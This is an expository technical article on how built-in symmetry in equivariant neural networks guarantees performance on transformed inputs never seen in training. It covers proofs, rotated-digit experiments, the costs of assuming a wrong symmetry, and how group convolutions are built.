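# Built-in symmetry as a guarantee for factor values never seen in training

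## What a symmetry promises about inputs never seen in training

An equivariant neural network's output changes in a known way when its input undergoes a certain transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. An invariant network is the special case in which the output does not change. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard networks for images, are equivariant to shifts. They slide the same small filters over every part of a picture, so shifting the picture shifts the network's internal responses with it. Cohen and Welling (2016) extended the construction to rotations and reflections in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, and other researchers have applied it to panoramic photographs, fluid flow and molecules.

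Most networks have no guarantee on inputs that differ from their training data, but a built-in symmetry provides one. If the network and the correct answer both respect the same set of transformations, a short proof shows that the network does exactly as well on a transformed input as on the original, even if training included nothing like the transformed one.

### Upright digits in training, turned digits in the test

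MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, roughly upright. In *Sorted Convolutional Network for Achieving Continuous Rotational Invariance*, Mo and Zhao (2023) trained an ordinary CNN on the MNIST training images, then rotated each of the 10,000 test images through a full circle in 10-degree steps. The network classified 99.43% of the upright test digits correctly, but only 44.53% of the full rotated set. They also trained a second network with the same number of learnable parameters, in which each filter sorts the pixel values on every ring around a point before weighting them. Rotation only changes the order of the values along a ring, so sorting removes its effect. This network was also trained without rotated digits, and it scored 99.04% on upright digits and 95.05% on rotated ones.

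Ordinary networks regularly collapse in such tests. Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a drop of about 55 percentage points in a similar test. They attributed part of the remaining 40% accuracy to the shapes of the digits, since a 0 looks much the same at any angle and a 1 or an 8 looks much the same after a half turn. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a small network on digits at five angles between −72 and 72 degrees and tested it around the whole circle. Accuracy peaked inside the training range and fell sharply on both sides.

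A factor of variation is a property that can change from one input to another, such as angle, position, size, colour or background. A held-out value is a value of one factor that is absent from the training data, as a half turn is for Dinh and Deny's network. Dinh and Deny also tested a held-out combination, in which each factor value appears in training but the combination does not. Their training digits had moved sideways or up and down, never both, and accuracy again dropped quickly on digits that had moved both ways.

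### Groups, orbits, and two ways to respect a symmetry

The mathematics starts from a group, a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives another member of the set. The four quarter turns (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group. A turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 180 gives 270, and a turn of 270 undoes a turn of 90. The five angles in Dinh and Deny's training set do not form a group, since two turns of 72 degrees make 144, which is outside the set. All shifts of the plane also form a group. A shift to the right followed by a shift downward is itself a shift, so a guarantee for this group includes combinations of shifts held out of training.

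A group action is the rule by which each transformation in the group changes a particular kind of thing. The same group can act differently on different things. For example, a quarter turn moves the pixels of an image, rotates an arrow by 90 degrees, and leaves the label "seven" unchanged. Under any action, applying two transformations in sequence must have the same effect as applying their composition. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. An image has an orbit of at most four images under quarter turns, while its orbit under all rotations is a continuous loop of images.

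Write f for the network, x for an input, and gx for the result of letting the transformation g act on x. The network is invariant if, for every x and every g in the group,

f(gx) = f(x).

Classification is the usual example, because a turned 7 is still a 7. The network is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

where g acts on the input on the left-hand side and on the output on the right-hand side. Finding outlines in a photograph is a task of this kind, and *Harmonic Networks* (2016) sets it against classification for exactly this reason: turn the photograph by 30 degrees and the correct outlines turn by 30 degrees. Invariance is equivariance with an action that leaves every output as it is.

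Forces, like outlines, rotate with the input. *Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) gives a small example in which a network receives three points in space and must predict scaled vectors that point to their centre of mass, much as an attracting force would. All the training points lie in one flat plane. When the validation points are randomly rotated in three dimensions, an ordinary network fails on them, while an equivariant network is about as accurate as it was in training, because the rotated examples are equivalent to the training examples under its built-in symmetry.

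### The proof

Let y(x) be the correct label of x, and suppose that the label is invariant as well: y(gx) = y(x). Let the error on x be any loss that depends only on the prediction and the correct label, ℓ(f(x), y(x)). Then

ℓ(f(gx), y(gx)) = ℓ(f(x), y(x)).

The equation follows by replacing f(gx) with f(x) and y(gx) with y(x). This is the symmetry guarantee. It holds for each input separately, so it also holds for averages. If test images are drawn from the same source as before and each is then rotated by any rule, the average error stays the same, even if an opponent chooses the worst angle for each image. The argument doesn't depend on training, so the guarantee holds however many rotated images the training data contained, even if there were none.

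For an equivariant network with vector outputs the proof needs one further condition, that the action on outputs preserves distances, as rotations do. Then

‖f(gx) − y(gx)‖ = ‖g f(x) − g y(x)‖ = ‖f(x) − y(x)‖.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves a version of this for world models, networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Enlargements don't preserve distances, so if g doubles every length in the output, the absolute error also doubles, and only the error relative to the size of the output stays the same.

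Real networks often satisfy the equations only approximately. *LieAugmenter* (2025) shows that the extra error on transformed data is then bounded by the difference between the network's output for a transformed input and the transformed output for the original input. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2020) illustrates this with forecasts of a fluid heated from below. One of its networks was equivariant, to measurement precision, to adding a constant velocity to the whole flow. Its error was 0.71 (in the paper's units) both on the original test set and after that change, while an ordinary network's error on the changed data was 2.94. Another network was equivariant to rotation with a small measurable discrepancy, and its error rose from 0.65 to 0.76 on rotated flows. Approximate invariance also explains the four-point gap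 between upright and rotated digits in Mo and Zhao's invariant network. The rotated images keep their original labels, so an exactly invariant network would have scored the same on both.

### Quarter turns, worked through

Suppose a classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns and correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 upright test images, or 95%. If every image is rotated by 90 degrees, the classifier's answers and the correct labels stay the same, so it gets the same 9,500 images right. The same holds at 180 and 270 degrees. Accuracy is therefore 95% on all four copies pooled together, and also on a version of the test set in which four in five images are upside down.

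The invariant network makes its mistakes on the same images at every angle, which is a stronger guarantee than equal average accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network also scored 95% at each of the four angles, but misclassified a different 500 images each time. An opponent who could pick the angle for each image could make it fail on 2,000 of them, reducing its accuracy to 80%. The invariant network would still score 95%.

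All of this depends on the label having the symmetry. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so Dinh and Deny left the nines out of their experiment. Mo and Zhao kept them, and cite the difficulty of telling the two digits apart as one reason invariant networks score slightly lower on upright images.

### Where the guarantee stops

An invariant network gives the same answer at every angle, whether that answer is right or wrong. A network that answers "3" to every image is perfectly invariant but gets only about one digit in ten right. In Wang's experiments on three-dimensional point clouds, the equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation, but it was 0.43 on a scale where 1 means doing no better than predicting that nothing changes. A larger network without the symmetry fitted the training orientations at least as well, but in the median run its error was 17 times larger at orientations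 outside them. Since the equivariant model's error is the same at every orientation for any setting of the weights, even before training, Wang treats a measured ratio of 1.00 between the errors outside and inside the training orientations mainly as a check that the code is equivariant. The model's accuracy has to be measured separately, on ordinary test data.

The guarantee also covers only the group that the designer chose, and the designer has to know that group in advance. *Spherical CNNs* (2018) introduced a task of classifying digits projected onto a sphere. An ordinary CNN trained only on unrotated digits had 11% accuracy on randomly rotated ones, about chance, against 94% for a network equivariant to rotations of the sphere. *PDO-eS2CNNs* (2021) reports 69.99% on rotated digits for a network equivariant to the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself. An arbitrary rotation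 is almost never one of those 60. Mo and Zhao found the same pattern in the plane. Three networks that are invariant only at particular angles, such as multiples of 30 or 45 degrees, scored 80.01%, 73.20% and 44.81% on rotated digits, while the networks designed for every angle scored between 88% and 95%.

The symmetry guarantee also does not cover new objects. The orbit of a photograph of a cup contains that cup at other angles, but no other cups. How well the network does on unfamiliar cups depends on what it learned from its examples. The guarantee does not cover a change of lighting either, because that is also outside the group of rotations. Mo and Zhao's experiment with photographs of 24 textures illustrates this, although they ran it for another purpose. They built rotation invariance into three standard image networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and DenseNet40. They trained each network once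 on photographs under three kinds of light, and once on photographs under a single kind that the test set did not include. With only one kind of light, accuracy fell from 95.99% to 72.28% for VGG16, but only from 99.70% to 98.41% for ResNet18 and from 99.47% to 98.53% for DenseNet40. This change also cut the training set to a third, which probably accounts for some of the loss. But all three networks had the same built-in invariance and VGG16 did far worse, so something other than the symmetry guarantee protected the other two against new light.

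### A separate claim: fewer examples for the same accuracy

Papers on equivariant networks often make a second claim, that symmetry reduces the amount of training data a network needs. Cohen and Welling put this claim first when they introduced their networks. It concerns test sets that resemble the training set, and it needs a different kind of proof. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) assumes that every version of an input is equally common in the data, so no angle is held out, and shows that a predictor without the symmetry has a higher expected error than its closest equivariant counterpart. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) also assumes that training and test data come from one distribution. The advantage can also disappear, as in the experiments of *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (2016), where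 a rotation-invariant CNN and a conventional one performed equally well once the digit dataset was itself rotation invariant. That result doesn't affect the symmetry guarantee, which compares a single network's errors on two sets of inputs.

Results on rotated digits can support either claim, depending on the training set. *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks* (Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues, 2022) collects both kinds of result for one test set. RotEqNet, in the table below, is an earlier rotation-equivariant network and one of the three in Mo and Zhao's comparison that are invariant only at particular angles.

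| Network | Test error after training on turned digits | Test error after training on upright digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 5.03% | 67.9% |
| RotEqNet | 1.09% | 20% |
| Sangalli and colleagues' network | 1.62% | 2.49% |

The symmetry lowers error by three or four points in the middle column, which reflects data efficiency. In the right-hand column, which tests held-out angles, the same ordinary CNN is useless and errors differ by tens of points. RotEqNet has the lowest error of the three in the middle column, but its error in the right-hand column is eight times that of Sangalli and colleagues' network. A low error on rotated digits is therefore evidence about unseen angles only if the training digits were upright.

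## Deciding whether a factor is a symmetry of the task

To get the symmetry guarantee for a factor, a designer has to answer four questions about the task before building anything, and the guarantee fails if any answer is no.

1. Is there a rule, known beforehand and the same for every input, that changes the factor's value?
2. Does combining any two of these changes, or undoing any one, always give another change in the set?
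3. When the rule changes an input, does the correct answer stay the same or change in a known way?
4. Does the set contain every change that the network will meet in use?

Without a rule for transforming x into gx, the equation f(gx) = f(x) is undefined and there is nothing to prove. The second question is whether the changes form a group. This matters because a network that is invariant to a change is also invariant to repeating it. If f(gx) = f(x) for every x, then f(ggx) = f(gx) = f(x). A network that is exactly invariant to a turn of 20 degrees is therefore also invariant to a turn of 40 degrees, and to a half turn, which is nine such turns. So no network can be exactly invariant to small tilts without also being invariant to large ones. Training on slightly tilted copies can give approximate invariance over a limited range, and some methods learn a suitable range from the data.

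The answers to the last two questions depend on the application, so the same factor can qualify in one and fail in another.

### Six factors put to the four questions

| Factor | Known rule? | Group? | Correct answer follows? | Range in use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the picture | Yes | Yes, away from the edges | Yes | Yes, while the object stays in the frame |
| Rotation in the image plane | Yes | Yes | Yes for most objects | Only if the group has every angle that occurs |
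| Mirroring of text | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Half turn of digits that include 6 and 9 | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Turning of a solid object in a photograph | No | – | – | – |
| Lighting | Only for uniform brightening | Yes, until pixels saturate | Usually | Rarely |

A shift moves every pixel by the same number of rows and columns, whatever the picture contains. Shifts form a group, except that a finite picture loses whatever crosses its edge. An object keeps its name after a shift and its position changes by a known amount, so shifting is a symmetry of both naming objects and locating them.

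Rotation in the image plane passes the first three questions in much the same way. The fourth needs more care, because the designer has to choose which group of rotations to build in. Quarter turns are enough for satellite images that arrive in one of four orientations, but not for loose parts on a conveyor belt, which can lie at any angle.

Mirroring is an easy rule to write down, and it forms a group with two members because two mirrorings cancel. But it is not a symmetry of letter recognition. Mirroring turns b into d and p into q, so for those four letters a designer could still ask for equivariance, with an output that swaps the letters in the same way. A mirrored R, however, is not a letter of the Latin alphabet, so no corresponding change of the output exists. If the task is only to detect that a photograph contains writing, mirroring leaves the correct answer unchanged and is a symmetry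 of the task.

Of the six factors, the rotation of a solid object in front of a camera is the easiest to mistake for a symmetry. Rotations in space form a group, and a car is still a car when it turns, but the rule has to work on the input, which is a photograph. Two cars with identical fronts and different backs give the same picture from the front and different pictures after a half turn, so no rule that starts from the picture alone can produce the right result for both. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014) instead uses a hidden representation of the three-dimensional scene, on which the rotation group acts. Such hidden variables are necessary once part of the object is out of sight. The representation has to be learned, so the proof no longer covers the photograph. If a scanner records the whole surface as points in space, rotation is a symmetry, because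 rotating the coordinates of the points is a rule that works for every object.

Some lighting changes follow a known rule. If every pixel is multiplied by the same number, dividing by that number undoes the change, unless some pixels have reached the brightest value the camera can record. Moving the lamp follows no such rule, because the new shadows depend on the shape and material of things in the scene, which the photograph doesn't fully determine. Most lighting changes in real use are of this second kind. Object type and background don't qualify as symmetries either, since no formula known beforehand turns one cup into another or a street into a beach.

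### What a wrong symmetry costs

Designers sometimes impose a symmetry that holds for only part of the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced three terms for the possible relations between a model's symmetry and the task, and *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* refined them so that they apply to one input and one transformation at a time. Let y(x) be the correct answer, as before, and take an input x that occurs in the data. Equivariance is

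- correct at x under g if gx also occurs and y(gx) = g y(x),
- incorrect if gx also occurs but y(gx) ≠ g y(x),
- extrinsic if gx never occurs.

A single task can contain correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance. In digit classification, equivariance to a half turn is correct for a 0, which stays a 0. It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 does not appear among normal digits.

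Whether the transformed input gx "occurs" depends on whether one counts only training inputs or also inputs met in use. The 2023 theory does not cover held-out angles, where a transformation that is extrinsic to the training data can be correct in use. For example, upside-down cups may be absent from the training photographs but common in a dishwasher. The symmetry guarantee is most useful in such cases, but the training data cannot confirm that it applies.

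Incorrect equivariance has a price that a designer can calculate in advance. An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit, so the best it can do is to give the label that is most common there. If an orbit holds 60% sixes and 40% nines, the classifier errs on at least 40% of that orbit, whatever its size or training. Adding up over all orbits gives

error ≥ Σ over orbits of min over labels c of P(the input is in the orbit and its correct label is not c).

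For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The bound is tight if the network can represent any invariant function, because it can then predict the majority label on every orbit. Suppose a fifth of all inputs lie in orbits with the 60–40 mixture, and every other orbit has a single label. The minimum error is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* tests the bound on printed digits with a network invariant to eight transformations, the four quarter turns and their mirror images. Sixes and nines make up a fifth of the digits, and a network that cannot tell them apart gets half of them wrong, so accuracy should not exceed 90%. The network reached 92.5%, probably because a rotated 9 is not exactly a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary CNN reached 96.62%. As expected, the invariant network lost accuracy on sixes and nines, scoring 63.08% and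 76.17%, while the ordinary CNN scored about 95% on both.

With handwritten digits the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 98.21% to 96.15%, because people write sixes differently from upside-down nines. Accuracy fell most on the digit 2, from 98.62% to 91.84%. A flipped 2 resembles a 5, and fives also lost more than three points. Fours and sevens had a similar problem under a quarter turn followed by a flip. These results are the closest thing to a measurement of the mirrored-text problem. They also show that adding reflections to a rotation group, which takes almost no programming effort, can do more harm than the rotations.

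When the output is a number instead of a label, an invariant network's best answer for an orbit is the average of the correct values, and its unavoidable squared error is their variance. If two equally common versions of an input have correct values 0 and 10, the network should answer 5 and will have a squared error of 25 on both. For vector outputs that rotate with the input, one takes the variance after rotating every correct answer back to a common orientation. This variance is zero exactly when the correct answers have the symmetry.

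A simulated robot provided a cleaner test, because the experimenters could set how often the symmetry was wrong. The robot's control network was equivariant to a left-right flip of the scene. One task was to stack a triangle on a cube, where flipping the scene should flip the movement. The robot also had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and a flipped movement is wrong in that task. If stacking makes up a share c of the tasks, the bound limits the success rate to 0.5 + 0.5c. The equivariant network's success rate followed that line closely, while an ordinary CNN's stayed about the same for every c.

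Extrinsic equivariance has no such simple penalty, because the data contain no conflict. The 2022 paper found that it doesn't necessarily increase error and that it improved performance considerably in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The follow-up paper constructed cases in which it does increase error. The smallest has four points in three-dimensional space, labeled by whether the third coordinate is positive or negative. An ordinary linear classifier can separate them. A linear classifier that is invariant to flipping the sign of the third coordinate has to ignore that coordinate, and the other two are arranged so that no straight line separates the classes. The invariant classifier therefore gets at most three points right, even though none of the flipped points is in the data.

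The robot version of this experiment used the same sorting task, but gave the left and right sides of the table different shades of grey. Flipped scenes no longer occurred, so the symmetry was extrinsic. The flip-equivariant network succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary CNN 99.5%. The shades contained enough information to tell left from right, but the equivariant network had to learn a subtle pattern of greys, while the CNN could use position directly. A symmetry can therefore hurt performance on the original data even when it is consistent with the correct labels there.

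### When every training image is upright

It is hard to tell from data whether a factor is a symmetry of the task if the factor never varies in them. If a training set contains endless examples of the sequence (A, B) with label C and none of (B, A), a statistical model fitted to it has no defined prediction for (B, A), and more examples of the same kind do not help. Upright photographs give equally little evidence about photographs at other angles.

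*Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) proposes starting with a network that is invariant to every transformation group the designer lists as a possible symmetry of the task. Training then removes an invariance only if the data contradict it.

Their justification is a causal model of how a dataset comes about. It starts with a hidden input in a standard form, such as an upright digit, X_hid. Transformations from two kinds of group then act on it. Those in G_D affect the label and those in G_I do not, and independent random variables U_D and U_I select which transformations apply:

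X = T(U_D, U_I) applied to X_hid,  Y = h(X_hid, U_D, U_Y),

where X is the observed input, Y its label, and U_Y is random noise. U_I does not appear in the formula for Y. Whoever collects the data therefore has no reason to vary it, and an economical collector keeps it at one value. On this view the absence of rotated photographs is itself evidence that rotation doesn't matter. The test data come from the same model with a different U_I that takes many values. The question is counterfactual: what would the network have answered if someone had turned this picture before recording it?

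The default depends heavily on the assumption about collectors, which can be false. People photograph things upright out of habit, whether or not the angle matters. A training set might contain photographs of a raised thumb, labelled "approval", and of an open palm, labelled "stop". Nothing in it contradicts invariance to a half turn, yet a thumb that points down means the opposite of approval. The default is therefore a reasonable guess only if the designer has thought about which groups to list.

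In the first of three theorems about this setting, Mouli and Ribeiro prove that the required invariance is stronger than ordinary invariance. Suppose the task is to decide whether a rod is upright or flat, so that rotation matters and horizontal shifts do not. A network that adds up the pixels inside a horizontal strip is invariant to horizontal shifts, because sliding the picture sideways does not change the sum. But if the rod shifts sideways and the picture then makes a quarter turn, the shift becomes vertical, so the rod can leave the strip and change the sum. In an experiment of this type, a network with strict invariance to horizontal shifts predicted the angle correctly for every training image, but for only 75% of test images shifted by 20 pixels before the rotation.

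The second theorem shows that the problem disappears when G_I is a normal subgroup of the group that G_I and G_D generate together, which means that ghg⁻¹ is in G_I for any h in G_I and any g in the larger group. Horizontal shifts don't meet this condition, because turning a picture back a quarter turn, shifting it sideways and turning it forward again gives a vertical shift. The group of all shifts of the plane meets it, so a designer who wants to ignore horizontal position but report the angle should ask for invariance to every shift.

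The third theorem shows how to arrange a neuron's weights so that training can remove one invariance at a time. A neuron is invariant to a finite group if averaging its weights over all the group's transformations leaves them unchanged. The construction divides the weight space by the exact set of groups to which the weights are invariant. For example, a neuron that looks at a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in three colours has 27 weights. If the groups are quarter turns and permutations of the three colour channels, three dimensions are invariant to both, six to rotation only, six to colour permutation only, and twelve to neither. The neuron can still represent anything an ordinary one can. A penalty in the training objective pushes it towards the dimensions with the most invariances, and the neuron uses the others only if that clearly improves the fit.

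The experiments used MNIST digits coloured red, with three groups: quarter turns, vertical flips and permutations of the colour channels. In one task, none of the three affected the label. Training images were all upright, unflipped and red, while test images had random angles, flips and colours. With only threes and fours in the data, the network without the penalty got 99.94% on validation images, which resembled the training set, but 49.51%, about chance, on the transformed test images. With the penalty, it got 99.00% and 94.89%. Validation accuracy did not predict the difference in test accuracy.

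The task was harder with all ten digits. The penalty raised test accuracy from 11.93% to 64.99%, still far below the 97.76% on validation images. Quarter turns and flips can make sixes look like nines and twos look like fives, so the symmetry that the task assumes only partly holds for this dataset. Mouli and Ribeiro had chosen threes and fours to avoid such conflicts. In another task, the network had to name the digit as well as the turn and flip applied to it, so only colour was irrelevant. There the penalty raised accuracy from 4.19% to 88.69%. The network remained sensitive to angle and was invariant to colours it had never seen.

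Results on number sequences were more mixed. In three of the four tasks, the networks were trained on ten integers in sorted order and tested on the same kind of numbers in any order. For the sum of all ten numbers, the method and DeepSets, a network that ignores order by design, both scored 100%, while a Transformer, the standard network for sequences, scored 20%. For the sum of every number except the first, the method scored 42% and DeepSets 2%. For subtracting the numbers in odd positions from those in even positions, the method scored 72% and no other network scored above 1%. In the fourth task, order mattered and training included all orders. The Transformer scored 100%, the method 96% and DeepSets 16%.

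The paper describes the accuracy as high across all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 42%. Part of the problem is how the penalty strength is chosen. The rule is to take the largest value whose validation accuracy is within five percentage points of the best. The validation data contain only sorted sequences, so several strengths with almost identical validation scores gave very different test results. For the sum of every number except the first, the same network with no penalty averaged 80%, though results varied enormously between runs. Anyone who uses the method on a real problem faces the same difficulty, because they lack the data needed to choose the strength.

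### Testing whether the data prefer some versions

Enforcing a symmetry can lower accuracy on ordinary test data even when the correct answer has that symmetry. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) trace this to distributional symmetry breaking, where some versions of an input are more common than others. This means that p(gx) ≠ p(x) for some x and g, where p gives how common an input is. Photographs of coffee mugs have a lot of it because mugs usually stand upright with the handle to the side, while photographs of baseballs have little because a ball can lie any way round. This is separate from a failure of the third question, which concerns the correct answers y(x), not how often each input occurs.

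The 6 and the 9 are hard to place as either distributional symmetry breaking or incorrect equivariance. Lawrence and colleagues treat them as distributional symmetry breaking, because they are different digits that only look similar, and note that networks with the symmetry still classify them accurately in handwriting. Under the 2023 theory, they are a case of incorrect equivariance. Each description fits some images. If a rotated 9 is identical to a 6, the error bound applies and no training can help. If it is only close, an invariant network can still tell the two apart, but it has to rely on smaller differences than a network that can use the angle.

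To measure how far a dataset prefers some versions, Lawrence and colleagues train a classifier to detect the transformations:

1. Split the data into two halves and leave one as it is.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each input in the other half.
3. Train a small network to tell original inputs from transformed ones.
4. Record its accuracy on inputs that it did not train on.

If every version is equally common, the two halves have the same distribution and the accuracy stays at 50%. If one version is much more common than the others, the accuracy approaches a maximum that depends on the size of the group.

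The maximum follows from a short calculation. Take an orbit with r versions, and let θ_i be the share of original data with version i. Among the transformed data each version has the share 1/r. On seeing version i, the best classifier guesses whichever source is more likely and is wrong with the smaller share. Each source supplies half of the inputs, so the best accuracy is

1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θ_i).

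If the original data contain m equally common versions, θ_i is 1/m for those and 0 for the rest. Since 1/m is at least 1/r, each of the m terms equals 1/r, and the accuracy is 1 − m/(2r). With upright images and quarter turns, m = 1 and r = 4, so the accuracy is 0.875. It can't be higher because a quarter of the "transformed" images are turned by zero degrees and are indistinguishable from originals. The accuracy is 0.75 with two equally common versions out of four, and 0.5 with all four equally common. For an infinite group, such as all rotations in space, a dataset with a single orientation allows an accuracy close to 1.

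MNIST scored 86.9% on the test for preferred orientation, almost exactly the ideal for a fully upright dataset. QM9, which has about 133,000 small molecules with calculated properties, scored 98.3% for rotations in space. Molecules have no natural upright position, but the software that generated their three-dimensional structures includes default alignment options. ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories, scored 93.9%, and the commonly used version had been aligned in advance. OC20 contains molecules on catalyst surfaces that lie parallel to one plane, and it also showed a strong preference for certain orientations. In rMD17, a set of simulated molecular motions, the result varied widely between molecules.

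The method also works outside geometry. In a dataset of crystals written as text for a language model, a classifier distinguished original from shuffled atom lists with 95% accuracy, although the order of the atoms has no physical meaning. The dataset's creators had already noticed that shuffling the lists during training made the generated crystals worse.

High values alone do not predict whether enforcing the symmetry will help. The table compares three datasets with different training and testing conditions. "Rotated" means random quarter turns for MNIST and random 3D rotations for the other two. QM7b is a set of 7,211 molecules, and its figures are errors in predicting the dipole moment, a vector that describes how charge is spread over the molecule.

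| Dataset and measure | Detection accuracy | Trained and tested on originals | Trained on rotated, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy (higher is better) | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 40.7% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy (higher is better) | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 16.9% |
| QM7b dipole, error (lower is better) | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 161 |

Training on rotated copies lowered accuracy on the original ModelNet40 test set by 16 points, and a fully equivariant network did slightly worse still, at 60.1%. The symmetry is nevertheless true, because the category of a chair does not depend on its orientation. As the last column shows, the network that did best on aligned objects was nearly useless on rotated ones, while training and testing on rotated copies gave 62.4%. Which network is better depends on the fourth question. Enforcing the symmetry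 lowers accuracy if the objects in use will always be aligned, as the benchmark's are, but it is the only one of these options that works if they may arrive at any angle.

Lawrence and colleagues prove that a rotation-equivariant network can't exploit the alignment of its training examples if the loss stays the same when the prediction and the correct answer are rotated together. Under that condition, rotating each training example and its correct answer by a different arbitrary amount doesn't change the loss for any setting of the weights. Training from the same starting point therefore takes exactly the same steps and ends at the same weights, whether the examples are aligned or randomly rotated.

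That matters only if alignment helps to predict the answer. To measure this, the researchers use an untrained equivariant network to assign an orientation to each input, and try to predict the label from the orientation alone. They repeat this after randomly rotating the inputs, which destroys any link between orientation and label. For ModelNet40, the orientation alone predicted the category with 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties in QM9, the ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05, so the alignment of the molecules barely helps to predict these properties. As a check, the researchers rotated the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis. The ratio rose from 1.03 to 3.54, and an ordinary network then outperformed an equivariant one. They don't yet have a threshold ratio above which building in the symmetry stops being worthwhile.

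For linear regression, the benefit of a true symmetry can be calculated exactly. Suppose n training examples have d features, of which d₀ are unaffected by the group, and the correct answer depends only on those d₀. Training on all transformed copies is then equivalent to using only the d₀ invariant features. If d < n − 1 and there is no penalty on large weights, the expected error on new data, excluding label noise, is σ²d/(n − d − 1) for ordinary regression and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) with augmentation, where σ² is the noise variance. With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant ones, that is about 1.02σ² against 0.11σ². In this setting augmentation always lowers the expected error, even when some versions of an input are more common than others.

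When there are more features than training examples, which is closer to the situation of large neural networks, augmentation can give a larger error than ordinary regression. A feature that changes under the group can be strongly correlated with an invariant feature that determines the answer, as the position of a handle is with being a mug. Ordinary regression can use the changing feature as a substitute for the invariant one, but augmentation removes it. Lawrence and colleagues show that augmentation gives the larger error if these correlations are very strong and involve fewer pairs of features than there are training examples. This can happen even with perfectly symmetric data, because the error with augmentation grows without limit as the number of invariant features approaches the number of examples.

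None of this explains why QM9 and QM7b, which are strongly aligned, still benefit from the symmetry on their original test sets. The alignment may exist only at the scale of the whole molecule. When Lawrence and colleagues cut the QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods of bonded atoms, the classifier's accuracy in detecting rotation fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. The same small group of atoms appears in many orientations across different molecules, and a network that treats those orientations alike has more examples of each group to learn from. In ModelNet40, accuracy was 55.6% for patches of ten neighbouring points and 96.6% for whole objects in the same experiment. Lawrence and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and have not established that local symmetry causes the improvement.

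## Building translation and rotation into the layers

Once a factor qualifies as a symmetry, the designer needs a network that satisfies f(gx) = g f(x) for every setting of its weights, so that training can change the weights freely without disturbing the symmetry. The standard method makes each layer equivariant on its own. If layers f₁ and f₂ both are, then

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)),

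so the two layers in sequence are equivariant as well, and so is any longer stack. The only condition is that g acts on the output of one layer in the same way as on the input of the next. A last step that gives the same result for every version, such as a maximum over all of them, makes the whole network invariant.

### Sliding one filter over a picture

Let I(q) be the brightness of a picture at pixel q. A filter ψ is a small grid of weights. A convolution layer places the filter at each position p, multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products:

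[I ⋆ ψ](p) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(q − p).

The results form a feature map, a new picture that is bright wherever the old one matches the filter. If someone shifts the picture by t, the pixel now at q was previously at q − t, and the layer computes

Σ_q I(q − t) ψ(q − p) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(q − (p − t)) = [I ⋆ ψ](p − t).

The first step only renames the pixels in the sum, each of which still appears once. The result is the old feature map, shifted by t. This holds for any weights, so the layer is equivariant throughout training. The argument requires an image without borders. Many CNNs also keep only every second value of a feature map, which limits the symmetry to shifts by an even number of pixels.

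The same renaming for a turn r about the centre gives

Σ_q I(r⁻¹q) ψ(q − p) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(r(q − r⁻¹p)).

The right-hand side matches the original picture against ψ rotated the other way, which is a different filter, so an ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. But Cohen and Welling point out that if an ordinary CNN happened to learn every rotated copy of a filter, its stack of feature maps would be equivariant, even though no single map would be. Their group convolution includes the rotated copies from the start.

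### Replacing shifts by a larger group

Let G be the group of all combinations of shifts and quarter turns. The first layer of Cohen and Welling's network places the filter not only at every position but in every way that G allows:

[I ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_q I(q) ψ(g⁻¹q).

The formula uses g⁻¹ because the weight now over pixel q came from g⁻¹q. If g is a shift by p, then g⁻¹q = q − p and the formula is the ordinary one. For a colour picture, each channel has its own weights and the sum also runs over the channels.

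The output has one value for every g, that is, for every position and every one of the four angles. The next layer's input is therefore a function F on the group, and its filter has to be one too:

[F ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), with the sum over all h in G.

A transformation u acts on F by the same rule as on pictures, (uF)(h) = F(u⁻¹h). The proof of equivariance then repeats the argument for shifts:

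[uF ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h F(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h)
= Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh)
= Σ_h F(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h)
= [F ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g).

The second line replaces h with uh, and the last is the old output with u acting on it. The same steps apply to the first layer, with pixels in place of h. This substitution works only because G is a group. Combining u with any h gives another member of G, and since u can be undone, every member appears exactly once. With a set such as Dinh and Deny's five angles, some of the new terms would fall outside the set and the two sums would differ.

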